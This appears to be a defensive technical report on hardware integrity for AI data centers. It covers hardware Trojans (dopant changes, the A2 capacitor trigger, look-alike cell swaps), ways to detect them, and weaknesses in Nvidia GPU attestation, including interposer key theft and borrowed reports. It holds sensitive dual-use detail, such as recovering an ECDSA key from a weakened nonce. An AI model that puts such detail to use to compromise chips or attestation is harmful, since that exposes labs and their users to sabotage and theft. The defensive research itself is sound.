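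A large commercial fab could easily make the chips for a 100-megawatt AI site. Such a site has 40,000 Rubin GPUs, each containing two pieces of silicon near the maximum size that a chipmaking machine can print. A wafer holds about 60 of these pieces, so the site needs at least 1,300 wafers, or about 2,700 if half the pieces are faulty. A large fab processes tens of thousands of wafers a month. But the order would be far too large for the shared prototype wafers of the accredited program. The Department of War (the Pentagon's name for itself since September 2025) still describes the program as serving "typically low volume needs".

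The harder problem is that moving a chip from TSMC to Intel would require redesigning it. The National Academies estimate that a complex chip project needs 300 to 400 engineers, and only Nvidia could authorize a redesign of its chips. A lab with its own accelerator design could choose Intel from the start, at similar expense.

It isn't clear that moving production from TSMC to Intel would improve integrity much. If Coleman's panel was right, the move would improve one of the safest steps and leave the riskier ones unchanged. A Trojan in a licensed circuit block would end up in Intel's masks just as it would in TSMC's. A lab worried about Chinese pressure on Taiwan would gain something, since Intel's Arizona staff work under American law. The lab would also be less exposed to a blockade, though that would reduce the risk to supply rather than the risk of tampering.

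Production evidence would be easier for AI companies to adopt than a new fab. The panel suggested that foundries could sell extra checks as a commercial service. Nvidia could ask TSMC for this service without moving any production, and a lab could then ask Nvidia to let independent reviewers examine the batch records. TSMC would have to share some of its most closely guarded data, and it has little reason to agree unless several big customers insist.

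An accredited fab could be more useful for the small devices that guard a cluster's boundary. A chip that enforces a one-way network link or stores encryption keys does not need a 3-nanometer process, and Malta's 12-nanometer process would be enough for most such designs. The chip could also be simple enough for outside experts to review in full before production. However, a lab might need only a few thousand of them, so its orders, like the Pentagon's, would be too small to interest a fab.

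## Searching chips for malicious changes: the four-chip microscope trial

Outside experts can review a simple chip design in full before production, but someone still has to check that the fab built the reviewed design. The most direct way is to open a finished chip, photograph its circuits with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the layout file. In a 2023 study, researchers in Germany and Belgium tried this on four real chips and found 37 of 40 changes. A later analysis of the same pictures showed that a careful attacker could have made changes that don't show up in them.

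### What a fab could change

A fab controls how silicon conducts by doping it, or adding traces of other elements. Depending on the type of doping, either positive or negative charges carry the current. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013) showed in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* that using the wrong type in a few places is enough to make a hardware Trojan.

The simplest example is an inverter, a gate that turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. It has two transistors. One connects the output to the supply voltage (a 1) when the input is 0, and the other connects it to ground (a 0) when the input is 1. With the wrong doping, the first transistor becomes a permanent connection to the supply and the second never connects the output to ground, so the gate outputs 1 whatever its input. The wires and transistor outlines stay exactly as designed.

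The researchers applied this to a random number generator modeled on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. It produces 128-bit numbers, which software can use as encryption keys. They fixed most of the generator's internal bits, leaving only 32 random. An attacker who knows the fixed values has to try about 4 billion keys instead of 2¹²⁸, and an ordinary computer can do that quickly. The output still passed a standard set of statistical tests for randomness and the chip's built-in self-test, which compares only a checksum of the output with the expected value.

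Doping changes can only alter existing circuits, so it is hard to use them to build a complicated trigger. Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) point out in *A2* that ordinary testing is therefore more likely to expose a Trojan made this way. Their own Trojan, also called A2, has a trigger that needs as little as one added gate, while a digital counter would need hundreds.

The trigger stores charge in a capacitor. Whenever a chosen wire in the processor switches, a little charge flows into the capacitor and then slowly leaks out. Normal programs switch that wire too rarely to fill the capacitor. When the attacker's program switches the wire rapidly, the capacitor's voltage passes a threshold and the Trojan sets the bit that gives a program full control of the processor.

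Each switch first fills a small capacitor, C₁, to the supply voltage V, and then connects it to the main one, C₂, which is at voltage V₀. The voltage on the main capacitor rises by

ΔV = C₁ × (V − V₀) / (C₁ + C₂)

If C₂ is nine times as large as C₁, each switch raises the voltage by a tenth of the remaining difference between it and the supply voltage, V. Ignoring leakage, the voltage after k switches is (1 − 0.9ᵏ) × V, which passes half the supply voltage on the seventh switch. An attacker who worries about accidental triggering can make C₂ larger.

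Yang and colleagues built A2 into an open-source processor and had the chip manufactured. The attack worked on the real chips, and a varied set of ordinary programs did not trigger it.

Designers can make this kind of attack harder. *T-TER* proposes running guard wires alongside the most sensitive wires, so that nobody can attach a Trojan without disturbing the guard wires. This adds an overhead of about 1%. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 designers in four teams tried to secure layouts for a 7-nanometer process against three attackers, but even the best layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses.

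### Forty changes in 3.4 million cells

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues used four chips that Moos had designed as a doctoral student, so they had both the finished chips and the original layouts. They couldn't add Trojans to finished silicon, so they altered the layout files instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) explains. The searchers then had to find where chip and file differed, as they would with an altered chip and a clean file.

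One team made ten changes to each layout at random positions. Standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that make up a chip's logic, sit in rows with filler cells in the gaps. Four of the changes replaced a working cell in the layout with filler, so that the chip would look as if the fab had added a circuit. The other six replaced a cell in the layout with a different one of the same size.

A second team searched for the changes without knowing where they were or exactly what to look for. They milled into each chip from the back and dissolved the remaining silicon with choline hydroxide to expose the lowest layer of circuits. They then took several thousand overlapping pictures with an electron microscope, and software joined the pictures, lined them up with the layout and cut them into individual cells.

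To find added circuits, the software looked for vias in places that should have held only filler. Vias are small metal plugs that connect a cell to the wiring, and they appear as bright dots. To find swapped cells, the software compared each cell with a picture of another cell with the same label.

| Process | Cells | Area | Imaging time | Added cells found | Swapped cells found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
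| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 34 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 23 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 53 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 36 hours | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

The software needed another two to five hours per chip. It raised 517 false alarms in total, or about one for every 6,600 cells, which a person could check by eye in a day or two. Dirt caused some of them. On the 28-nanometer chip, a single hair or speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. The university expected better results from a clean room and from microscopes designed for photographing chips.

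The searchers missed three of six swaps on the newest chip, but this matters less for most Trojans, which need several altered cells, because an examiner has to find only one. If the examiner had an independent 50% chance of missing each swapped cell, a Trojan made of ten would escape about once in a thousand times. A2 would also be hard to hide, since it puts a new cell into empty space, and the searchers found every added cell. But the swaps in the trial were random, and a real attacker would choose the ones that are hardest to see.

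### Cells with opposite functions that look the same

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) searched the same pictures for such swaps. They compared the positions of the vias rather than whole images. To remove the effects of dust and noise, they overlaid 50 examples of each type of cell and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. The similarity of two types is the share of their vias that match.

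Their software flagged a cell if another cell type fitted it better than the one named in the layout. It found all 24 swapped cells, including the three that the first team had missed. At 28 nanometers it raised 91 false alarms for swapped cells, compared with 343 for the older method. At 65 nanometers it raised more than 5,000, because bright flaws in the pictures looked like vias.

The perfect score was partly luck, because the original team happened not to swap cells that look identical. Dorschel and colleagues found such pairs in three of the four cell libraries, the catalogs of standard cells that designers use for a given process. They found one pair at 90 nanometers, one at 40 and five at 28. The closest pair at 65 nanometers scored 0.97.

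In most of the look-alike pairs, the two cells give opposite outputs for the same input. One pair is an inverter and a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged. Another is an XOR gate, which outputs 1 if its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 if they are the same. An attacker can therefore reverse a signal by swapping one cell for its look-alike, without moving any wires. The nine cell types in the five pairs occur about 9,600 times on the 28-nanometer chip, so an attacker would have many cells to choose from.

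To show what an attacker could do with this, the researchers laid out Ibex, a small open-source processor, with the same cell libraries. Part of its circuitry checks whether a program may perform a protected operation. Three swaps in the 65-nanometer version, or two in the 28-nanometer version, made this check always pass. Any program could then read encryption keys from protected memory. The researchers never manufactured these processors, but they already had pictures of nearly all the cells from the earlier chips, so they could tell what a microscope would show.

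This backdoor is crude because it is always on, so a tester would expose it by running an ordinary program that attempts a forbidden operation. Adding a secret trigger would take many more swaps, and the researchers did not build that version. They also considered only attackers who swap cells from the same library and pictures taken from the back of the chip.

Better pictures might separate some of the pairs. Some electron microscope techniques can show doping, which would also help detect the Trojans of Becker and colleagues. But using them across a whole chip would be expensive. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) cites an estimate that good pictures of the contact layer alone, just above the transistors, cost 16 times as much as pictures of a metal layer. Photographing the chip from the front would do little to distinguish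 the XOR and XNOR pair, because their contacts are in the same places.

Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse in newer processes. The average similarity between cells was about 0.37 at 40 nanometers and 0.5 at 28. The trend is plausible because smaller cells have more regular shapes, but the data include only one library at 28 nanometers and none below it.

A designer can fix this by telling the layout software not to use the nine look-alike types. In the 28-nanometer Ibex, this increased the chip's area by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer look like anything that belonged there. Foundries could also give every cell its own pattern of vias. An AI lab that buys finished GPUs can do neither, although it can ask Nvidia whether its designers avoid such cells.

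### From one square millimeter to 1,600

The 28-nanometer chip had just under one square millimeter of circuits. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU has two pieces of silicon of roughly 800 square millimeters each. At the speed of the 2023 trial, one microscope would need almost seven years to photograph the GPU.

That estimate is too low because smaller circuits need sharper images. If each pixel is one nanometer wide and takes two microseconds, imaging one square millimeter takes 23 days. Imaging one full layer of one GPU takes about 100 years and produces 1.6 million gigabytes of data. A government could finish that layer within a year by buying a hundred microscopes or using models that scan with many beams at once.

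There would also be more false alarms. If a Blackwell GPU contains 10 billion standard cells, which is only a rough guess, the newer method's error rate at 28 nanometers would produce about 620,000 false alarms. A full-time analyst spending one minute on each would need five years to check them all.

The trial also covered only the lowest layer. A Trojan that reconnects existing gates through the wiring above would not appear in those pictures, so for a full inspection, examiners must also strip and photograph each metal layer. Intel's 18A process puts power wiring on the back of the chip, so an examiner would have to remove that wiring to reach the transistors from that side.

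Stacked memory makes inspection even harder. Each Rubin GPU has eight stacks, each with twelve memory chips and a base layer, which add 104 pieces of silicon to the package. The pieces in a stack are thin and bonded together, so an examiner has to grind through one to reach the next. The memory arrays are so repetitive that an altered cell should stand out from its neighbors, but a change to the less regular base layer would be harder to spot.

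A more realistic plan is to photograph only the most sensitive parts of the chip, such as the circuits that store its keys. Those parts might take up a few square millimeters. An attacker who expected this would avoid those areas, but some Trojans, including A2, have to connect to a sensitive wire somewhere.

### Methods that leave the chip working

An inspection that doesn't destroy the chip could in principle cover every accelerator in a cluster, but the available methods either show too little detail or take too long.

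X-rays come closest to the detail of an electron microscope. Experiments in Switzerland in 2017 and 2019 resolved features smaller than 20 nanometers in three dimensions, but only over areas far below one square millimeter. The experiments also needed a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* quotes Puschner and colleagues, who called X-ray scanning more promising for the future than stripping chips, though still at an early stage.

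Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a camera can photograph circuits through the back of a chip. Huang, who built the open laptop, has proposed this as a way for owners to inspect their devices. The method is quick and harmless to the chip, but the wavelength of the light limits the detail to about a micrometer (a thousand nanometers). A Blackwell GPU has around 130 transistors per square micrometer, so an infrared picture could show that a large block of circuitry was missing or added, but not that one gate had changed.

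Laser probing also uses infrared light, but it measures what the transistors are doing. In *Trojan Awakener*, Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik (2021) stopped a chip's clock, made its supply voltage ripple about 80,000 times a second, and scanned the back of the chip with a laser. The ripple affected the light reflected from transistors that were on differently from the light reflected from those that were off, so the scan could reveal even a dormant Trojan.

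The researchers tested the method on 28- and 20-nanometer FPGAs, chips whose circuits the customer configures after manufacture. They detected changes as small as one bit in the configuration. They did not test silicon that a fab had altered, so their argument that the method should also reveal doping changes and the A2 attack is untested. The method would miss a change confined to the wiring unless that change affected the reflected light.

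The researchers' beam was about one micrometer wide. A special lens can narrow this to 250 nanometers, which would still cover about six transistors on a Blackwell GPU. Each pixel took two to five milliseconds, so with pixels half a micrometer wide, scanning one square millimeter would take about four hours and a whole GPU about eight months. The chips survived, but the researchers had to remove capacitors from the circuit boards, and they pried the lid off one chip with a knife after cooling it in a household freezer. An AI lab would not want to do that to thousands of GPUs it planned to use.

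Side-channel methods measure a chip's power use, heat or magnetic field and look for differences from a clean chip. *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014), the longer version of the doping paper, reports that these methods typically miss Trojans more than 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the chip. Even at the 10,000 limit, a Trojan in a Blackwell GPU would need about 20 million transistors for these methods to detect it.

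Ashok, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, used a diamond sensor to map the magnetic field above an FPGA. One picture covers about 16 square millimeters and takes one to five minutes. Their software sorted the pictures into groups without knowing which configurations were clean, and it detected Trojans whose triggers made up at least 0.5% of the logic. Krachenfels and colleagues mention that this kind of sorting works only if at least one device in the set is clean. If the fab altered every chip, the software would have no difference to detect.

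| Method | Smallest detail | Speed | Does the chip survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope | A few nanometers | 12 to 50 hours per mm² in the 2023 trial | No |
| X-rays from a synchrotron | Under 20 nanometers | Far less than 1 mm² per scan in 2019 | In principle |
| Infrared camera | About 1 micrometer | Fast | Yes |
| Laser probing | 0.25 to 1 micrometer | About 4 hours per mm² with the wider beam | Yes, but its board needs changes |
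| Magnetic imaging | 5 to 10 micrometers | 1 to 5 minutes per 16 mm² | Yes, with its package opened |
| Power measurement | None, it measures the whole chip | Fast | Yes |

### How many chips to destroy

Because the most detailed method destroys the chip, a buyer can use it only on a sample. If a fraction f of the chips is altered, a randomly chosen chip is clean with probability 1 − f, and n of them are all clean with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one altered chip is therefore

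1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, the buyer has to test 299 chips if 1% are altered and 2,995 if 0.1% are. In a site with 40,000 GPUs, that means destroying 0.7% or 7.5% of them. At an assumed price of $40,000 each, the destroyed GPUs alone would cost about $12 million or $120 million. If only one GPU in the site is altered, the buyer has to destroy 38,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

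This calculation assumes that every test is perfect. If a test catches an altered chip with probability d, f in the formula becomes f × d. An examiner who misses half the altered chips needs about twice as many tests, or 598 at f = 1%. If the Trojan consists entirely of look-alike cells, d is zero for pictures like those in the trial, so no number of these tests will find it.

Microscope time is a bigger obstacle than the price of the chips. Even at the speed of the 2023 trial, imaging 299 Blackwell GPUs with one microscope would take about 2,000 years.

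Fewer tests are needed if the attacker has altered the masks. Every chip made with them contains the Trojan, so f is 100% and one perfect test is enough. A fab could avoid this by keeping a second, altered set of masks and using it for only part of the order. Ashok and colleagues think a fab would do so if the gain justified the extra cost, which an SL5 attacker could certainly afford.

A fab would normally print a whole wafer with the same masks, so a buyer who knew which wafer each chip came from could test one chip per wafer instead of choosing at random. The chips for 40,000 GPUs come from roughly 1,300 to 2,700 wafers. One chip from each is still far too many to photograph in full, but the sample would cover every wafer, whatever fraction the attacker had altered. The buyer would need honest wafer records from the foundry and would have to pick the samples itself, because a dishonest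 supplier could hand over clean ones.

### Who has the layout file

Nvidia, TSMC and whoever makes the masks have the complete layout of a Blackwell or Rubin GPU. An AI lab that buys the GPU has no layout to compare its microscope pictures with. It could compare several GPUs with each other, which might expose a Trojan in some of them but not one in all of them.

The lab can't rely on TSMC's copy of the layout, because someone inside the fab could have altered it along with the chip. The lab needs a copy from Nvidia, and it has to trust that nobody tampered with the design before Nvidia sent it out. Nvidia has strong reasons to refuse. The layout is one of its most valuable secrets, and the firms that license circuit blocks to it would also have to agree.

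A reduced layout file might be an acceptable compromise. Puschner, Moos and colleagues explain in *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs* that the layouts they released show only the outline of each cell and an anonymous label for its type, without the wiring or the insides of the cells. Dorschel and colleagues used these files to find every swapped cell, so Nvidia could in principle give similar files to an independent laboratory. The laboratory could then check the cells but not the wiring.

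Nvidia could also inspect its own chips and publish the results. That would protect a lab against a dishonest fab, but not against a dishonest employee at Nvidia. Google and Amazon are in a better position with the accelerators they design, as is any lab that commissions its own.

Inspection is far more practical for the small chips that could guard a cluster's boundary. A lab that commissioned such a chip would have its layout and could keep look-alike cells out of the design. If the chip had 10 square millimeters of circuits on a 28-nanometer process, one microscope could photograph its lowest layer in about 16 days. Ten samples would take just over five months. If each test were perfect, they would give a 95% chance of finding a Trojan in at least 26% of the chips.

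## How an Nvidia GPU proves its identity, and who holds the keys

An AI lab can check a GPU without cutting it open by requesting an attestation, a signed statement of which chip it is and what firmware it is running. Nvidia has built this function into its data-center GPUs since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The check needs no laboratory, and the lab can run it on every GPU it intends to use instead of a sample. But almost every step relies on a key or a list that Nvidia controls, and no step examines the circuits.

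### One attestation from start to finish

Nvidia has published only outlines of the process. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of the rest by intercepting traffic between an H100 and its driver, the software the host computer uses to control the GPU.

During manufacture, equipment burns a secret number, the device identity key, into tiny fuses on the chip. Nobody can change the key afterwards, and only a security processor inside the GPU can read it. The GPU signs data with this private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Nvidia certifies that the public key belongs to a genuine GPU by issuing a signed file called a certificate. A provisioning key signs this certificate, a key for the GPU model signs the provisioning key's certificate, and Nvidia's root key signs the model key's certificate.

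Whenever the GPU starts, it performs a measured boot. The boot ROM, which is permanent code in the chip, runs first. The GPU then loads its firmware in stages, checking Nvidia's signatures and calculating hashes. It combines some of these hashes with its fused secret to produce another key pair, the attestation key, so different firmware results in a different key. The device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key. On some boards, a separate controller from the American chipmaker Microchip also checks the earliest firmware.

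Suppose a lab wants to load encrypted model weights onto a GPU. A program called the verifier sends the GPU a challenge, a random 256-bit number. The GPU includes this number in its report so that an attacker can't replay an earlier one. The report also contains 64 records with hashes of firmware and settings, plus the versions of the driver and the startup firmware. The GPU signs the report with its attestation key.

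The verifier checks the chain of certificates from the GPU's up to Nvidia's root. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It queries an Nvidia server to check whether Nvidia has revoked any certificate in the chain. It then downloads Nvidia's reference values for the stated versions and compares them with the hashes in the report. The GPU fails if any hash doesn't match.

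The lab can then release the decryption key. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that does this for a computer's disk. A key server compares the computer's signed measurements with the expected ones and sends the disk key only if they match. If someone has changed the firmware or the core of the operating system, the disk stays encrypted. A lab could use the same method to prevent a machine with unapproved firmware from decrypting its weights.

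### The host processor and multi-GPU systems

A GPU cannot protect a model on its own. As Intel (2026) explains, the host processor has to run a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that the host's operating system can't read it. The GPU driver runs inside this virtual machine and agrees with the GPU on the keys that encrypt the traffic between them. An attacker who breaks into the virtual machine can therefore also access the data on the GPU.

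The lab needs a signed statement from each of the host processor and the GPU. Intel's verification service checks the processor's statement and normally forwards the GPU's to Nvidia. One request can cover eight GPUs, so a site with 40,000 GPUs would need 5,000 requests.

Large models also need many GPUs that exchange data directly. On Hopper, Nvidia's multi-GPU mode encrypts traffic between the host and the GPUs but leaves the links between GPUs unencrypted for speed. Blackwell encrypts both, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

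Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found that on a server with eight Blackwell GPUs, a customer could verify the processor and each GPU, but not the program that sets up the switches between the GPUs, or the routes it had chosen. That program runs on the host, outside the protected virtual machine. Valid GPU reports therefore don't show that the program is sound, though a lab that owns its servers can control it by other means.

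Yin and Wang, who work for the confidential computing company Phala, also measured how much the protection slows the GPUs. Matrix multiplication ran at 99.8% of normal speed. Running language models for users was 13% to 27% slower, because data queued up between the host and the GPU. Changing one software setting recovered 57% of the loss in one test. Most of the figures come from single runs, so only the large differences are reliable.

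Nvidia advertises confidential computing across the whole rack for its current generation, Vera Rubin. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* reports that this covers the processors, the GPUs and the links between them. Nvidia also designs the Vera host processor, so a buyer of these racks no longer has to trust Intel or AMD. But the buyer also loses a second company's separate check, because Nvidia now certifies both the host and the GPU.

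### What a valid report proves

A valid attestation report shows that something with access to a key certified by Nvidia signed a fresh challenge, that Nvidia has not revoked the certificate, and that the reported hashes match Nvidia's list. This is much less than absolute trust, although Nvidia promotes its attestation service with the phrase "Establish Absolute Trust in Your GPU Infrastructure". The report is still useful because it exposes a counterfeit GPU without a valid key, or firmware altered by someone who could not forge Nvidia's signature.

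The hashes cover firmware and settings, so a Trojan in the GPU's arithmetic circuits would leave all 64 records unchanged. A Trojan in the security processor could replace the real hashes before signing.

A Trojan could also leak the signing key through the signatures themselves. Nvidia's GPUs use ECDSA, a signature method based on elliptic curves. Each signature consists of two numbers, r and s, and requires a new secret random number, k:

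s = (h + r × d) / k

Here h is the hash of the report and d is the private key, and the arithmetic wraps around at a large fixed number. Anyone who learns k can rearrange the formula to get the private key:

d = (s × k − h) / r

Becker and colleagues' doping Trojan left a random number generator with only 32 unpredictable bits. If a similar Trojan did the same to k, the random number used in each signature, an attacker could recover the private key d from a single signature by trying all 4 billion possible values of k and testing each resulting d against the public key. The signatures would still pass every check. Nobody has publicly shown such a Trojan in an Nvidia GPU, and a chip that calculates k from the message and the private key would not be vulnerable to this particular attack.

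A match with the reference values shows that Nvidia released the firmware, but the firmware could still be unsafe. If a government or a criminal forced Nvidia staff to sign a malicious version and add its hashes to the reference values, every GPU running it would pass the check. Governments have tried to compel a signature before. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write and sign software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way to unlock the phone.

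Outsiders can't easily look for such a change, because most of the relevant firmware is secret. Gu and colleagues scanned the roughly four million addresses through which a host can read an H100's control registers. With confidential computing switched on, 1,042 of them still returned data. These registers have no public documentation, and the researchers urged Nvidia to explain why they remain readable. They also found that some information about commands passing between the host and the GPU was unencrypted, and reported this to Nvidia.

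The firmware hashes in the attestation report describe what the GPU loaded at startup, so they may not reveal an attacker who later exploits a flaw in the running firmware. The report also doesn't show where the GPU is.

### Who has to be honest

| Party | What it controls | What it could do if compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's certificate staff | The root and provisioning keys | Certify a fake GPU |
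| Nvidia's firmware staff | Firmware signing keys and reference values | Approve malicious firmware |
| Nvidia's revocation service | Answers about revoked certificates | Conceal that Nvidia has revoked a key |
| The fab and test plants | The circuits, and perhaps the device identity key | Add a Trojan or copy the key |
| The host processor's maker | The processor's keys and firmware | Approve an unprotected host |
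| Microchip, on some boards | The controller that checks early firmware | Weaken one of two checks |
| Whoever runs the verifier | The decision to pass or fail a GPU | Pass a GPU that should fail |

The risk at the test plant depends on what generates the identity key stored in the chip's fuses. If equipment outside the chip generates it, someone with access to that equipment may be able to copy it. If the chip generates its own key and releases only the public half, nobody at the plant needs to see the private half. A lab should ask Nvidia which method it uses.

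A lab can run the verifier itself, but this removes only one of the parties it has to trust. Intel's local verifier, for example, still gets the reference values and revocation status from Nvidia. Nvidia's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* describes a method that sends the evidence to Nvidia's cloud. This is probably the simplest choice for a company without security specialists, but it also depends most on Nvidia, which is a drawback for a lab worried about a compromise there.

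Nvidia states that the cloud service also collects customers' IP addresses and the unique identities of their GPUs. An intruder in the service could learn which chips a lab owns and perhaps when it installs more.

An isolated cluster can't contact Nvidia. It could import the reference values on a disk, because they stay the same for a given firmware version. Checking for revoked certificates is harder, since an answer imported on Monday won't show that Nvidia revoked a certificate on Tuesday. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* describes a check that prevents the reuse of old answers, in which the verifier confirms that the revocation answer contains a number from its own request. An isolated verifier would have to skip this check, or send its request out and wait for someone to carry back the answer.

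### Copied keys and borrowed reports

In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks on the host processors that GPU attestation relies on. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) traces all three to how server processors encrypt memory. Encrypting the same data with the same key always gives the same result, so an observer can recognize repeated values without decrypting them.

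| Attack | Memory | Equipment cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, used in newer servers | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |

*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, notes that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The researchers built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which is easy to get for anyone who has the server to themselves.

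They extracted keys from machines that Intel's system rated fully up to date. With one of these keys, they could sign a statement that any computer, even one with no protection, was a secure Intel machine.

The researchers presented a genuine report from a GPU in another computer as their own, so they did not need to extract a key from an Nvidia GPU. This worked because Nvidia's report did not identify the virtual machine using the GPU. Combined with the forged Intel statement, the report caused the customer's software to treat a job as protected when it was not. Goodin lists the H100, H200, B100 and B200 as affected.

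The processor makers did not promise a fix. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that its technology is not meant to stop physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation for the same reason. Intel also indicated to the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Nvidia told Goodin that physical controls, along with protections such as Intel's, reduce the risk to its GPUs. Goodin points out that Nvidia had previously advertised protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers".

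A lab with its own guarded data center is in a better position than a customer who rents machines from a stranger, because it can list the identities of the processors and GPUs it has installed and reject all others. This is close to one of the remedies Chuang and colleagues recommend. The list would stop a report borrowed from an unknown GPU, but it can't distinguish a listed device from something else using a copy of that device's key.

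The studies also suggest that an attacker could tamper with a shipment without leaving a trace. According to Goodin, the interposer can be removed after the attack. Someone with access to a server in a warehouse could therefore extract its processor's attestation key, remove the interposer and send the server on. Inspectors would find no added part, because the attacker would only have copied the key. To use the copy, the attacker would still have to connect another machine to the lab's key server, which is difficult in an isolated cluster.

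Some attackers can copy a key without touching the hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's EPYC Milan, a 2021 server processor, that extracted the secret seed from which the processor derives its attestation keys. Since each key depends on the seed and the firmware version, an attacker who has the seed can calculate the key for fully patched firmware and use it to sign a convincing report. An update can fix the vulnerability, but it can't replace a seed that the attacker already has.

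### The 2022 theft of Nvidia's certificates

Some of Nvidia's signing keys have already been stolen, though not the ones that matter for attestation. In February 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into the company's network. It later published part of what it took, including two code-signing certificates and their private keys, which Nvidia had used for Windows software. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them, for compatibility. Criminals soon used the stolen keys to sign malware.

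There is no public evidence that Lapsus$ obtained the keys that sign GPU firmware or certify device identities. Companies usually keep such keys in special hardware that signs files but never releases the keys. This prevents copying, but an intruder who takes over a computer authorized to use the hardware may still be able to get a file signed.

Lapsus$ was a loose group whose known members included teenagers, so it was far weaker than an SL5 attacker. The theft is a good reason for a lab to ask how Nvidia guards its firmware keys and how many employees must approve a signature, though it doesn't show that an SL5 attacker could reach those keys.

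### The H20 dispute

China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia in July 2025 about alleged backdoors in the H20, just after the United States allowed sales of the chip to China again, having stopped them in April, CPO Magazine reported. Nvidia published a denial in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. It also urged American politicians to drop the idea of building tracking or shutdown controls into chips, calling them a "gift to hackers and hostile actors".

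A Chinese buyer had no good way to check this denial. A valid attestation would have shown that the H20 was running firmware approved by Nvidia, but Nvidia was the company under suspicion. Ordinary tests could not have ruled out a hidden function, and neither could microscope images without Nvidia's layout file to compare them against. The denial itself could not settle the matter, because a dishonest company would have issued the same one.

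Both sides had other motives. Nvidia wanted to keep selling in China, and the Chinese government wanted companies to buy domestic chips. In August 2025 Chinese authorities reportedly discouraged companies from using the H20. An American lab has more reason to trust Nvidia than the Chinese regulator did, but it has little more technical evidence than the regulator had about what is inside the chips.

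### Ways to depend less on Nvidia

One remedy is to let the customer install keys. When a GPU arrives, the lab could have it generate a new key pair internally. The lab would then sign a certificate for the public key and accept only GPUs with a certificate it had signed. Someone who stole Nvidia's root key could then no longer add a fake GPU to the cluster. Nvidia's firmware would still generate the new key, so the lab would have to trust that firmware at least once.

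The lab would gain more if the GPU also required the lab's signature on every firmware update. A malicious version that Nvidia signed under pressure would then not run unless the lab signed it too. Caliptra and some other open designs for roots of trust support such an owner's signature. The startup process that Gu and colleagues reconstructed has no such step.

A public log would make it harder to target one customer in secret. Nvidia would add the hash of each firmware version to a list that anyone can read and that doesn't allow deletions. Such logs usually combine the hashes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one hash covers the whole list. Proving that a version is in a log of a million entries takes only about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

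If a lab's verifier rejected all firmware missing from the log, an attacker would have to list the malicious version publicly, where an unexplained entry might attract attention. Apple uses a similar log for the servers that process AI requests from its phones. The GPU firmware log would contain only hashes, though, so it would show that a version exists but not what it does. The log would also be little help if Nvidia sent the same malicious firmware to everybody.

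Independent reviewers need to read the firmware's source code to learn what it does. They should also build the firmware from that source and confirm that its hash matches Nvidia's reference value, since otherwise the code they reviewed may not be the code Nvidia ships. Large customers have obtained this kind of access from other chipmakers. Google's engineers reviewed AMD's security processor in 2022 and Intel's system for confidential virtual machines in 2023, and they found ten security problems in Intel's system. Nvidia has published the source of some of its drivers but not of most of the firmware involved in attestation. Reviewers would have to examine each new version, because a review doesn't cover later changes.

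A lab can also identify a GPU without using any of Nvidia's keys. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) fingerprints each chip by small differences in its memory timing. A lab could record the fingerprint on delivery and compare it later, which might expose a substitute GPU that carried a copied key. This check would not expose a Trojan that was already in the chip at delivery.

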